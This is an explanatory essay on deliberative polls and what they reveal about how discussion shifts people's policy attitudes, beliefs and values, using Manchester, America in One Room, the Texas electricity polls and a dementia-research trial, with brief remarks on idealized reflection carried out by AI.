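# How structured deliberation shifts people's values, and what that implies for reflection run by AI

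## What is a deliberative poll, and what does it measure?

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public on an issue, bring those people together for a few days to discuss it and question experts, and then ask them the same survey questions again. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers have run over 150 such polls in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions.

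Deliberative polls bear on a much older question about what people would come to want if they had more time and better information, and had to answer people who disagreed with them. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through thought experiments. Deliberative polls provide some measurements, but these are limited because the polls last days rather than years and mostly ask about policies rather than ultimate ends. The question has recently become practical because some people who work on artificial intelligence propose that AI systems should do this kind of reflection on humanity's behalf.

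### From the random draw to the second survey

Fishkin first proposed the deliberative poll in an *Atlantic Monthly* article, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Poll Aims to Create an 'Authentic Public Voice'*. He was criticizing the ordinary opinion poll. George Gallup, who pioneered polling in the 1930s, had hoped it would give a whole nation something like a New England town meeting, but many respondents had barely thought about the views they gave. *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell's 2002 account of the first deliberative poll, cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared the same people's answers to the same question two years apart. The answers looked roughly as if a small group had a steady opinion and a much larger group was picking at random.

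Voters' lack of information may not matter. They might use shortcuts, such as a trusted party's endorsement, to reach the position they would hold if they were well informed, or their errors might cancel out in the average. Researchers had tested these claims by comparing well-informed and poorly informed survey respondents of similar background, but the two groups may differ in ways that surveys don't record. A deliberative poll instead gives the same people more information, so researchers can see whether their answers change.

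The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. The team drew forty parliamentary constituencies, then one polling district in each, then names from the electoral register. Interviewers completed the first survey with 869 people, a response rate of 74 per cent, and mentioned the event only at the end of the interview. That order matters because people who know they are about to debate crime on television start reading about it. The invitation came with £50, a weekend in a good hotel and a tour of a television studio. 301 people turned up, about a third of those interviewed and roughly a quarter of those drawn.

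So the participants had partly selected themselves. Luskin and colleagues compared them with the interviewees who stayed at home on 102 items and found statistically significant differences on 14, when chance alone would produce about five. Most of the differences were small. The clearest was in knowledge. Before the event began, participants were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer to five of eight factual questions.

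Before the weekend each participant receives a briefing booklet that sets out the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. Typically an advisory board of people with a stake in the issue checks the booklet for balance and accuracy. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, count the weeks at home as part of the treatment, since participants begin following the news and discussing the subject with family and colleagues. They also regard this preparation as lopsided, because people left to themselves consult sources and friends they already agree with.

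The weekend is meant to correct for that. Organizers randomly assign participants to small groups so that each person hears a wider range of opinion than they usually would in daily life. Manchester had twenty of these groups. A trained moderator keeps the talk civil, encourages shy people to speak, restrains talkative ones and makes sure the group discusses every major argument in the booklet. The groups also write questions for panels of experts and politicians who disagree with one another. These questions are about costs and trade-offs, where a single expert's answer could sway all the participants. The Manchester participants spent about ten and a half hours in discussion: five and a half in their small groups, three with the experts and two with members of parliament from the three main parties.

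Fishkin and Luskin list the conditions that discussion must meet to count as deliberation. Participants support their arguments with reasonably accurate facts and hear replies to them; they talk and listen with respect; they judge an argument on its merits, whoever makes it; and every view that a significant part of the population holds gets some attention. These conditions are all procedural, so none requires a participant to accept a particular moral premise or reason in a particular style. That is part of why the results are interesting as evidence about values. Requiring participants to start from impartial concern for everyone, for example, would build some of the conclusion into the process.

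At the end the participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in confidence. They take no vote and issue no joint statement.

The Manchester poll had no control group, a separate sample that answers both surveys without the briefing or organized discussion in between. Without one, a change in the answers might reflect what was in the news. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll that had a control group. At *America in One Room*, held in Dallas in September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Before and after, they rated 47 specific proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The control group, another 844 people, answered essentially the same questions over about the same period.

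The event's estimated effect is then the participants' average change minus the control group's. If participants moved from 6.0 to 5.0 on some proposal while the control group moved from 6.0 to 5.7, the weekend's estimated effect would be a drop of 0.7 points, with the other 0.3 attributed to outside events. Luskin and colleagues consider this design very close to a randomized experiment, though they note that some people drop out between the first interview and the event. The design measures the combined effect of the booklet, the small groups, the experts and the anticipation of the event, so a before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate their effects.

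### Juries, conferences and assemblies

Political scientists use the word *minipublic* for any group of ordinary people, chosen largely by lot, who meet to learn about a public question and discuss it. The deliberative poll is one of several designs. Fishkin and colleagues describe citizens' juries as samples of up to two dozen or so people who try to agree on recommendations, and consensus conferences as groups of about fourteen people whom the organizers pick from a larger pool of volunteers. A citizens' assembly is larger and takes longer. British Columbia's had about 160 members, who met over successive weekends and arrived at a recommendation.

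All of these require the group to produce a joint result, such as a recommendation, whereas a deliberative poll does not. A recommendation is more useful than a set of questionnaires to a government that wants advice, but the poll has two advantages for studying how thinking changes people's minds. Participants don't have to go along with the group to finish, and a sample of several hundred is large enough for statistical tests, unlike a jury of twenty. The confidential answers will still show any agreement the participants reach.

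### Attitudes, beliefs and values

A *policy attitude* is how strongly a person favours or opposes a policy, expressed as a point on a scale. A *belief* here is a view about what is true, including what a policy would do. A *value* is something a person cares about for its own sake.

Suppose a woman wants fewer break-ins on her street and favours long prison sentences because she believes they stop burglars from stealing again. Over the weekend she hears evidence that prison makes young burglars more likely to reoffend, finds it convincing, and leaves in favour of community service. Her policy attitude has changed because her belief has changed, but she still wants fewer break-ins.

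She could also have moved to the same point on the scale because her values changed. She might still believe that prison works but have come to care more about what happens to the burglar. A survey with questions only about sentencing would record the two cases identically.

The Manchester questionnaire was meant to measure policy preferences, beliefs about the world and values separately. It had forty-nine items on policy preferences, three on what Luskin and colleagues call empirical premises (debatable claims about how the world works), eight true-or-false questions of fact, and some items on underlying values, such as whether people should always obey the law. Participants answered the value items only once, before the event, because the designers expected little change in them. They answered the other items twice. This was reasonable for a study of crime policy, but the first deliberative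 poll therefore cannot show whether anyone's values changed.

The results look much like the example of the woman with the burglars. Average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale. Agreement that prison hardens criminals rose slightly, from 3.35 to 3.48, and the share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 per cent. Luskin and colleagues, who watched the discussions, thought that many participants had also learned how expensive prison is.

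The data separate beliefs from attitudes less clearly than the definitions do. Terry Kirby, reporting for *The Independent*, which co-sponsored the event, gave the main result as a fall from 57 to 38 per cent in the share of participants who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime. That seems to be a belief about what prison does, but Luskin and colleagues count items on a scale from "very effective" to "not at all effective" as policy preferences. Some of the recorded change in what people favour is therefore a change in what they think works.

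Beliefs and values can also be hard to separate. Support for a suspect's right to stay silent under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Experts who favoured such protections had asked participants to imagine being wrongly accused. A participant who changed her mind after doing this may have learned no new facts. She may have come to care more about fairness to suspects, or she may always have cared but never had occasion to apply that concern. Luskin and colleagues say they cannot use their data to separate the effects of new information from those of a new perspective.

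### The attitude a person would hold on full consideration

Organizers of deliberative polls usually claim that deliberation makes people's opinions better, not just different. This claim needs a standard of "better" that does not depend on the researcher's own politics. The usual candidate is the *full-consideration attitude*, written A\*, which is the attitude a person would hold on an issue with unlimited information and reflection. By definition, it is the attitude that best fits that person's own values and interests, so two people with different values can have different full-consideration attitudes on the same policy without either being mistaken.

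To compare actual attitudes with A\*, researchers put both on a scale from 0 to 1. On a five-point question, "strongly disagree" becomes 0, "disagree" 0.25, the neutral answer 0.5, "agree" 0.75 and "strongly agree" 1. If A is the attitude a person holds now, its closeness to the full-consideration attitude is

closeness = 1 − |A − A\*|

where the upright bars mean the size of the gap, whichever way it runs. Closeness is 1 when the two coincide. It is 0 when a person strongly favours a policy that she would, on full consideration, strongly oppose.

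Suppose the woman started the weekend at 0.75 on longer sentences and ended it at 0.5. The survey records the same movement whatever her A\* is, so it can't show whether the weekend brought her closer to what she would think with everything in view. Her closeness rose from 0.5 to 0.75 if her A\* is 0.25, but fell from 0.75 to 0.5 if her A\* is 1.

Nobody can observe A\*, because no one has ever had unlimited information. Theorists assume it exists in order to say what deliberation is for. The case that a deliberative poll moves people towards A\* is therefore indirect and rests on the quality of the process. If participants learn accurate things and hear both sides, they should see better which policies serve what they care about. That is plausible, but a before-and-after survey cannot confirm it by itself.

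Luskin and colleagues call the intervention relatively mild. They say that it cannot make up for a lifetime's inattention, and that the final answers are not those of an ideally informed public. They put more weight on the changes than on the end points, because the changes suggest the direction in which ideal opinion would differ from actual opinion. This holds only if more information and thought would not reverse the changes. Somebody who learns over a weekend that prison is expensive may favor it less, then favor it more again after a year of reading criminology. Luskin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such reversals.

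The definition of A\* takes a person's values as given, or at most as something she comes to see more clearly. If reflection changes the values themselves, her full-consideration attitude could be the one that serves the values she started with or the one that serves the values she ended with. The formula works with either and doesn't determine which to use. This problem matters more for values than for crime policy.

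### Idealized reflection

*Idealized reflection* is a real or imagined process that works out what people would value under better conditions of knowledge, time and reasoning. It extends the idea behind A\* from policies to values. Some philosophers have used it to define what is good for a person, or what she ought to do, as roughly whatever she would want for herself if she knew the facts and had thought it all through. People concerned with advanced AI have taken it up because the designers of a very capable system have to give it some aims, and building in present-day values may make today's moral mistakes permanent. Several proposals would instead have the system find out what people would endorse after long reflection, and be guided by that. An AI might also be able to take in the whole literature on a question and follow an argument for the equivalent of centuries, which no human gathering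 can do. But participants in a deliberative poll report their own views at the end, whereas the conclusion of an AI that reflects in people's place is a prediction about them. Its overseers could not check that prediction against A\*, just as the organizers in Manchester could not check their results against it.

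## How far do views move, and is the direction predictable?

Researchers can check whether the outcomes of deliberative polls follow a pattern. If a weekend of discussion moved opinion in unpredictable directions, nobody would have much basis for predicting where a far longer period of reflection would take it.

"Predictable" can mean several things here. The weakest claim is that the average answer to a question will move at all, and the evidence for it is strong. There is fairly good evidence for a stronger claim, that a second poll on the same issue, with different participants and speakers, will move the same way as the first. The evidence is thin that polls on unrelated issues all move toward the same values, such as equality or concern for people in other countries. Forecasts of which way each answer will go, based on ordinary survey data, have a mixed record.

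### How often the average moves

*Net change* is the shift in a group's average, either up or down. *Gross change* is the average size of individual shifts, regardless of direction. If ten people in a group of twenty each move up a point and the other ten each move down a point, gross change is one point and net change is zero.

In *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, Han, Fishkin and Luskin reviewed 22 deliberative polls from around the world and found that the average attitude usually moved by more than chance would explain, though the amount varied with the issue and the setting. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* reports Fishkin's own count from nine national polls, in which 72 per cent of 58 attitude indices (each combining related questions) changed.

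Single questions move less reliably than indices, which combine several questions. *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) reports statistically significant changes on 42 per cent of the 146 policy questions in eight polls about electricity in and around Texas. Part of the gap arises because combining questions cancels some of the random noise in each, which makes the same movement easier to detect. In the first three Texas polls, about half of the individual questions changed significantly, but 27 of the 32 indices did.

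### America in One Room

A statistically significant change can still be small. The 2019 weekend in Dallas gives a better idea of how far views move. The survey organization NORC recruited the participants and the control group from a standing national panel. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, count 523 participants, three fewer than the first report on the event. Participants stayed in the same group of about 13 all weekend. They discussed each of the five issue areas in that group and questioned experts on it, in 90-minute sessions.

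Fishkin and colleagues summarized the results using the 26 of the 47 proposals that most divided the parties. A proposal qualified if at least 15 per cent of Democrats chose one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans chose the other. In each party, most of the members who took a side also had to be on the side nearer their party's end of the scale. The researchers then reversed the scales where necessary, so that 0 was always the most liberal answer and 10 the most conservative, and averaged each person's answers.

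| Issue area | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 1.2 left |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 1.0 left |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 0.2 left |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 0.1 left |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 0.5 right |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 0.3 left |

The control group hardly changed over the same period, so news events are an unlikely explanation. Views on some individual proposals moved much more than the averages. Among Republicans, support for some of the most hardline immigration measures shifted by 40 percentage points, as did support for some of the most ambitious redistributive measures among Democrats. Ten months later, much of the overall movement had disappeared.

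Views moved left in four areas and right in one. Someone who knew only that these voters would become better informed could not have deduced these directions.

### Eight polls about electricity

The result of a single poll might depend on one eloquent expert or one badly worded question, and the obvious check is to run it again. Eight electric utilities did roughly that between 1996 and 1998, because the Texas regulator required them to consider customers' preferences when planning how to meet future demand. Each utility invited a random sample of its customers, and about 200 came. Few people hold firm opinions about electricity planning, so it is a good subject for seeing how information affects views, but a doubtful guide to issues on which people are already committed.

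Across the eight events, 231 experts answered questions, and 141 of them did so at only one event. The first three polls, in Corpus Christi, Abilene and Shreveport, used nearly identical questionnaires. Luskin and colleagues built eleven indices from them, each running from 0 to 1. Six of these indices moved as follows.

| Support for | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building fossil-fuel plants | +0.18 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
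| Importing power | +0.07 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| Cutting demand through efficiency | +0.14 | +0.11 | +0.15 |
| Limiting environmental damage | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Using renewable energy | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Competition between utilities | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.20 |

All eighteen changes are statistically significant. None of the eleven indices rose significantly in one city and fell significantly in another. The sizes of the changes were less consistent. Support for importing power, for example, rose more than three times as much in Abilene as in Corpus Christi.

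*Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) found much the same pattern in all eight polls. The share of participants who wanted their utility to pursue energy efficiency first rose in every poll. The share who put renewable energy first started at more than half and fell in many of them. The answers did not seem to depend on who had spoken. Two of the report's four authors had helped to stage the polls, so it isn't an independent check.

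These Texans became "greener" on some questions but not others. They gave renewable energy a lower priority and became more willing to build fossil-fuel plants, but also more willing to pay for wind and solar power. According to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998), a majority in Houston would pay nothing extra for renewables before the weekend, and afterwards a majority would pay at least $6.50 a month. Across the eight polls, the share willing to pay something rose from 52 to 84 per cent. Lehr and colleagues, who observed more than 100 small-group discussions, thought participants had realized that renewables could not yet meet all of a utility's needs and that efficiency was cheap and easy. A forecast of a general shift toward environmental values would have been right on several questions and wrong on several others.

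The eight Texas polls are the best evidence that the direction of change repeats, but they are not fully independent. They took place in one region within about two years, and the first three utilities had the same parent company. One of the clearest early results also did not repeat in the later polls. Support for competition fell in all of the first three polls, when hardly anybody at the events discussed deregulation. By the last five, deregulation had become a political issue, and the booklets and experts addressed it directly. Support then rose in some polls and fell in others, mostly by too little to distinguish from chance. Repeating the topic was apparently not enough to repeat the result when the content of the discussion changed.

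The format of the discussion may matter less. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a randomized trial in Finland that assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, join a video call with a human moderator, or use Stanford's online platform, which automates moderation. Opinions shifted similarly in all three groups. The finding mostly held in a later trial in Nepal. Gelauff and colleagues helped build the platform, so they have an interest in its success.

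### Do different issues move toward the same values?

In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) examined whether views moved in a common direction across polls on unrelated subjects. They collected 65 survey statements on which participants in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark had significantly changed their views. Coders who did not know the hypotheses scored how strongly each statement expressed five values: liberalism, cosmopolitanism (seeing issues across national borders), sustainability, egalitarianism and collectivism.

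The researchers then compared these scores with the change in agreement for each statement. If support for a statement rose from 36 to 51 per cent, its change was +15. A positive correlation means that participants tended to move toward statements expressing that value. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect relationship, and 0 would be none. The correlation was 0.02 for liberalism, −0.13 for sustainability, 0.21 for cosmopolitanism, 0.17 for egalitarianism and 0.11 for collectivism.

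Gastil and colleagues read this as neutrality between left and right combined with a modest pull toward cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist positions. The pull is very modest, since a correlation of 0.21 means that a statement's cosmopolitanism accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in how agreement changed. The reported p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that large if there were no real relationship, was 0.04, but it comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. Counting both directions would double it to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for collectivism looks like a mistake, since Gastil and colleagues report 0.09 but a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements gives about 0.19.

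The data have problems too. Many of the 65 statements came from the same few polls, so they amount to fewer than 65 independent pieces of evidence. Stanford had also published only the questions on which opinion changed significantly. Gastil and colleagues acknowledge this and present the study mainly as a demonstration of the method.

When the researchers separated the statements by type, the correlation rose to 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism on the 25 statements about how the world works, such as whether free trade creates jobs. So if participants moved in a common direction, they did so mostly in their beliefs about facts. The researchers chose this split after seeing the first results and had few statements to work with, so the result needs to be repeated on new data.

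America in One Room only partly fits the pattern. Participants shifted left the most on immigration and foreign policy, as might be expected if deliberation made them more cosmopolitan. But they became less supportive of redistribution, when a shift toward egalitarian views should have made them more supportive.

The shifts at a later event in the series, on electoral reform, are even harder to place on a single scale. Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports that Republicans moved a lot on voting rights for people with felony convictions, while Democrats came to accept paper voting records and random ballot audits, both originally Republican positions. It quotes Alice Siu, one of the organizers: "We can never predict what participants' opinions will be after deliberation." The Texas polls suggest this is an overstatement for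 a subject that has already had several polls, though she may well be right about a new one.

The data for a better test probably exist. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants held on the Stanford platform by December 2025. Researchers could code every question from these, including those on which nobody's views moved.

### Forecasting the shift from ordinary surveys

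Political scientists had a way to estimate informed opinion without bringing people together. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, describes the method. Researchers survey people to test their knowledge of politics, ask which policies they favour, and record their income, sex, race, party and other characteristics. They then use a statistical model to estimate how knowledge relates to opinion for people of each background, and to calculate what everyone would say if they had a top score on the test.

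With only one background characteristic, the model might look like this:

predicted support = a + bK + cG + d(K × G)

Here K is a person's knowledge score from 0 to 1, and G is 1 for renters and 0 for homeowners. The researcher estimates a, b, c and d from the survey, sets K to 1 for everybody and averages the results. The last term lets knowledge move the two groups in different directions. Suppose the question is about a cap on rents and the estimates are 0.5, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. When K goes from 0.5 to 1, a renter's predicted answer rises from 0.65 to 0.70 and a homeowner's falls from 0.45 to 0.40. If there are equal numbers of each, the average stays the same even though everyone has moved.

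In practice the average often does move. Larry Bartels used the method on American presidential elections and estimated in 1996 that incumbents did almost five percentage points better than they would have if all voters had been fully informed. Scott Althaus applied it to a wide range of policy questions in his 2003 book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. His simulated public was less hawkish and less isolationist than the real one. It was also less conservative on social issues and equal rights, but more conservative on the environment, morality and the role of government. It was warier of expanding domestic programmes and fonder of free-market solutions, according to passages from the book quoted in *Opinions of the Politically Informed*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

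These results can serve as a rough forecast of what happened in Dallas sixteen years later. Althaus's simulations predict a shift to the left on foreign policy and, if immigration counts as a social issue, on immigration, and a shift to the right on the economy. All three predictions are correct, and these were the three largest shifts in Dallas. The simulations also predict a shift to the right on the environment and probably on health care, but the Dallas participants moved slightly left on both. Three out of five is no better than guessing, though getting the three largest shifts right is somewhat encouraging. The comparison is loose because the surveys behind the simulations used different questions and an earlier generation of voters.

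Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, made a tighter comparison by applying both methods to the same respondents. With both, political awareness strongly affected what people favoured across a range of policy areas. That counts against the idea that uninformed voters already reach the positions they would hold if informed. Forecasting would also require the two methods to agree, question by question, on which way opinion moves.

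What people say during a discussion can also help predict how their group's views will move. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links transcripts to surveys for 116 small groups at one event, using a large language model (an AI system trained on text) to help classify 6,232 statements. The more support people voiced for a proposal, the more their group's opinion tended to move toward it. This relationship was stronger when speakers justified their statements well, but not when their arguments were more novel. The finding helps explain how groups move, but it can't be used to predict a shift before the discussion takes place, and a group that voices a lot of support for a proposal may already be changing its mind.

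### Where a common direction could come from

If deliberation pushes opinion a particular way on some issue, the most reassuring explanation is that participants learned the facts and adjusted their views. In Texas, the share of factual questions that participants answered correctly did rise, by 22 percentage points on average. If learning caused the shifts in opinion, the participants who knew most at the end should also have moved furthest in the group's direction.

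Luskin and colleagues tested this on six of their indices, controlling for each person's starting view. Better-informed participants moved further toward importing power and using a mix of energy sources, and further away from competition. Knowledge made no reliable difference on efficiency or renewables. Better-informed participants moved against the group's growing support for fossil-fuel plants, which came disproportionately from people who knew less. The test is crude because knowing which agency regulates electricity prices doesn't help anyone decide what kind of power plant to build. Still, the results only partly support the information account.

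Critics have instead suspected the organizers of political motives. Gastil and colleagues quote the legal scholar Richard Posner, who thought many advocates of deliberation wanted particular political outcomes. Suspicion has also come from the left. In 2010 the economist Dean Baker dismissed as propaganda a series of budget forums run by a different organization and partly funded by a conservative donor.

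The organizers' main answer is that opponents check one another's work. In Texas, the committees that wrote the booklets included environmentalists, consumer groups, shareholders, large industrial customers and the oil industry, and every member had to agree that the text was fair. This guards well against obvious slant. The turnover among the experts also makes it unlikely that a few persuasive speakers produced the Texas results. But a committee can agree on something that is wrong or incomplete, and participants at the same event worked from the same booklet. A fairer test of the briefing's influence would give randomly chosen participants different versions, each approved by a different committee.

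A balanced booklet also can't remove a bias in the activity itself. Gastil and colleagues suggest that asking people to look for the common good, as equals, may make them think more about collectivist and egalitarian considerations. They add that some conservative principles, such as the view that people are responsible for their own misfortunes, are awkward to voice in a mixed group. A participant who holds that view may keep quiet in front of an unemployed person, so the group hears less of the argument for it. Defenders of deliberation could reply that meeting the unemployed person is part of becoming informed, and the survey data fit either account.

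The choice of proposals matters more than any of this for claims about left and right. Fishkin and colleagues concede that, depending on the issues, "deliberation can move people significantly in either direction." If the same voters had discussed only the economy, they would probably have shifted half a point to the right. Even with the same five areas, the overall result depends on how many proposals come from each. The reported shift across all 26 proposals is 0.27 points to the left, but giving each area equal weight makes it 0.40. Neither figure measures the political direction of deliberation in general, because nobody has a representative sample of all possible policy questions.

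The remaining concern is who agrees to come. Before the Dallas weekend began, participants were already 0.33 points more liberal than the control group, a bigger gap than the weekend's overall shift. They were also more likely to have a degree. Subtracting the control group's change accounts for the initial gap in views, but it doesn't help if the people who came respond differently to discussion from the people who didn't. Fishkin and colleagues answer that the two groups began with similar scores on most questions of general political knowledge and were about equally ready to grant that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons.

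Only about 8 per cent of the customers whom the Texas pollsters tried to reach ended up attending, but they differed significantly from the other interviewees on just 6 per cent of the policy questions, about what chance would produce. Age, income, education, race and the other background characteristics together explained only between 1 and 7 per cent of the variation in how attitudes changed. If older and younger people change their views in much the same way, having too many older people in the room does little to distort the overall result. But people who give up a weekend to discuss electricity with strangers may be easier to persuade than those who stay at home, and none of these comparisons measured that.

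## Do values change, or only beliefs about policies?

Almost all the shifts described so far are in people's answers about policies, which can change because of a new belief or a new value, as with the woman and the burglars. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know where moral reflection leads, because a theory of reflection has to predict lasting changes in what people care about. Facts about wind turbines have little to do with ethics and go out of date within a few years.

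It is also the hardest gap in the evidence to fill, because few polls measure values, and those that do mostly ask about practical goals closely tied to the policy under discussion.

### One shift, several possible causes

A rough model shows the difficulty. Treat a person's support for a policy as the sum of its expected effects on the things they care about, with each effect multiplied by how much they care:

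support = (weight on value 1 × believed effect on value 1) + (weight on value 2 × believed effect on value 2)

Suppose a pollster asks a man whether his electricity company should add a surcharge to bills to pay for wind power. He cares about clean air (with a weight of 0.4) and low bills (0.6). On a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), he expects the surcharge to have an effect of +0.5 on the air and −0.5 on bills. His support is therefore (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × −0.5) = −0.1, which is mild opposition. The table shows two ways a weekend of discussion could make him a mild supporter.

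| | Weight on clean air | Believed effect on air | Weight on low bills | Believed effect on bills | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 | +0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| After, with a new belief | 0.4 | +1.0 | 0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| After, with new weights | 0.6 | +0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

A new value would have the same effect. If he came to care about leaving fuel for later generations, with a weight of 0.25, and thought the surcharge would help with that (+0.8), the sum would again rise by 0.2, to +0.1. A poll only about the surcharge would record the same rise whichever of these changes had happened.

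One remedy is to ask about his beliefs as well. If his support rises while those beliefs stay the same, his values may have changed, or he may have changed his mind about something the questionnaire didn't cover, such as whether wind farms cause blackouts. Researchers who infer value change this way are measuring any change in support that their belief questions don't explain.

Asking him directly how much he values clean air has a different problem. He can say that clean air and low bills are both very important without giving up either. We can see how he weighs them only when he has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

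### Goals and trade-offs in Texas

The Texas electricity polls came closer than most to measuring these weights. Luskin and colleagues asked participants to rate goals that a utility might serve, such as protecting the environment or keeping the supply reliable, and classed these ratings as values. The average rating changed significantly on 9 of the 18 items, so values changed about as often as answers to policy questions and questions about how the world works, both of which changed 42 per cent of the time. The designers of the Manchester poll had expected values to stay the same, and these figures give some reason to doubt that.

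These figures are weaker evidence than they look, though. Seventeen of the 18 items come from the first three polls, which used nearly the same questionnaire, so they are probably roughly six questions, each asked three times. Also, most people value a reliable electricity supply only as a means to other things, such as keeping the lights and the fridge on.

The individual questions are more informative than the totals. Some asked how important a goal was, then how important it was even if achieving it was expensive. Average answers on a scale from 0 to 10 changed as follows.

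| Importance of | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting everyone's basic needs | 8.50 → 8.46 | 8.73 → 8.91 | 8.85 → 8.80 |
| Meeting them even if it is expensive | 6.31 → 6.98 | 6.77 → 7.62 | 6.79 → 7.49 |
| Reducing pollution | 8.94 → 9.33 | 8.79 → 8.86 | 9.14 → 9.13 |
| Reducing it even if it is expensive | 6.90 → 7.98 | 6.74 → 7.49 | 6.98 → 7.71 |
| Using the cheapest fuel | 8.66 → 7.58 | 8.69 → 7.31 | 8.61 → 7.24 |

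Answers hardly changed on questions that left out cost, and only the change on pollution in Corpus Christi was statistically significant. On questions that included cost, every change was significant. Participants seem to have wanted the same things as before but given them more weight relative to cost, which made them more willing to pay.

That may not have been a change in values. Scores of 8.5 or 9 out of 10 leave little room to rise, so the first kind of question could have missed a real increase in concern. Luskin and colleagues also suspect that many participants learned how little some of these benefits would cost, because a couple of extra dollars a month per customer adds up. If participants expected a large increase in their bills on Friday and a small one by Sunday, they had changed a belief about cost. They also don't seem to have come to care less about low prices. When they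 had to rank keeping costs low against other goals, its rank rose in Corpus Christi and stayed about the same in the other two cities.

Wang, Fishkin and Luskin (2020), in *Does Deliberation Increase Public‐Spiritedness?*, take a more confident view. They test an idea from Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill, that discussing public affairs makes people more willing to support what benefits the community, even when that requires some personal sacrifice. Their data come from seven regional polls on energy in Texas, evidently part of the same series. Participants became willing to pay more for renewable energy, conservation and meeting everyone's basic needs, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they had become more public-spirited.

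The amount people would pay for something is a better measure than a rating of its importance because it shows what they would give up. The Environmental Defense Fund, which advocates for clean energy, reports that the median amount participants in Houston would pay each month for energy efficiency rose from nothing to $3. But willingness to pay depends on beliefs as well as values. Someone who thinks wind turbines don't work will pay nothing for them, however much she loves clean air. People who would pay also breathe the cleaner air themselves, so they may not be making a sacrifice for others.

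Willingness to pay for other people's basic needs is the best evidence of public spirit here, since most of those who pay would get little back. But participants in Abilene and Shreveport also became significantly more inclined to think that low-income customers were paying too much. They may have cared just as much about poor households before and only learned that these households were worse off than they had thought. The polls also had no control group, and participants didn't have to pay anything.

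### Taking risks for other people's benefit

A randomized trial about dementia research offers a more personal test. People with advanced dementia cannot consent to take part in a study, so a relative usually decides for them as their surrogate. *Effect of public deliberation on attitudes toward surrogate consent for dementia research* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2011) covered whether society should allow this. *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2013) used the same trial to examine what people wanted for themselves and their families.

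The researchers telephoned random numbers around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and recruited 503 people aged 50 or over. They assigned 212 to a day of deliberation, 141 to receive the experts' slides by post, and 150 to a control group that only filled in surveys. On the deliberation day, participants heard two 45-minute talks, one on Alzheimer's research and one on its ethics, with time for questions, and held three discussions in groups of five to seven. Everyone answered the survey about a month before the deliberation day, around the day itself, and about a month afterwards.

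The survey described four studies of increasing risk, from one that required a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from the spine, to an early trial that would deliver genes into the brain by surgery. For each study, people rated whether they would want to take part if they became unable to decide for themselves, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". They also said whether they would enrol a loved one, and how much leeway they would give a relative to go against their stated wishes.

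| Effect of deliberation compared with the control group | Lumbar puncture | New drug | Vaccine | Gene transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part oneself, same day | +0.30 | +0.23 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| Taking part oneself, a month later | +0.26 | +0.19 | +0.21 | +0.27 |
| Enrolling a loved one, same day | +0.43 | +0.29 | +0.34 | +0.19 |
| Enrolling a loved one, a month later | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.28 |

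All sixteen effects are statistically significant. The estimates are also conservative, because Kim and colleagues counted everyone assigned to deliberate, and only 160 of the 212 turned up. If the absentees were unaffected, the effect on those who came would be about a third larger, or around 0.4 points for the lumbar puncture. The people who received only the slides mostly didn't change, which is evidence about whether reading or talking causes the change.

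The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Texas polls, but it doesn't show whether participants' values changed or only their beliefs. Participants had heard about the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study, which might have put them off research, but they had also heard about the rules that followed. They may have come to care more about helping future patients. They may equally have decided that modern research is safer than they had thought, and Kim and colleagues did not analyse any question about how dangerous people thought each study was. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the experts may have influenced the group in ways the researchers did not detect.

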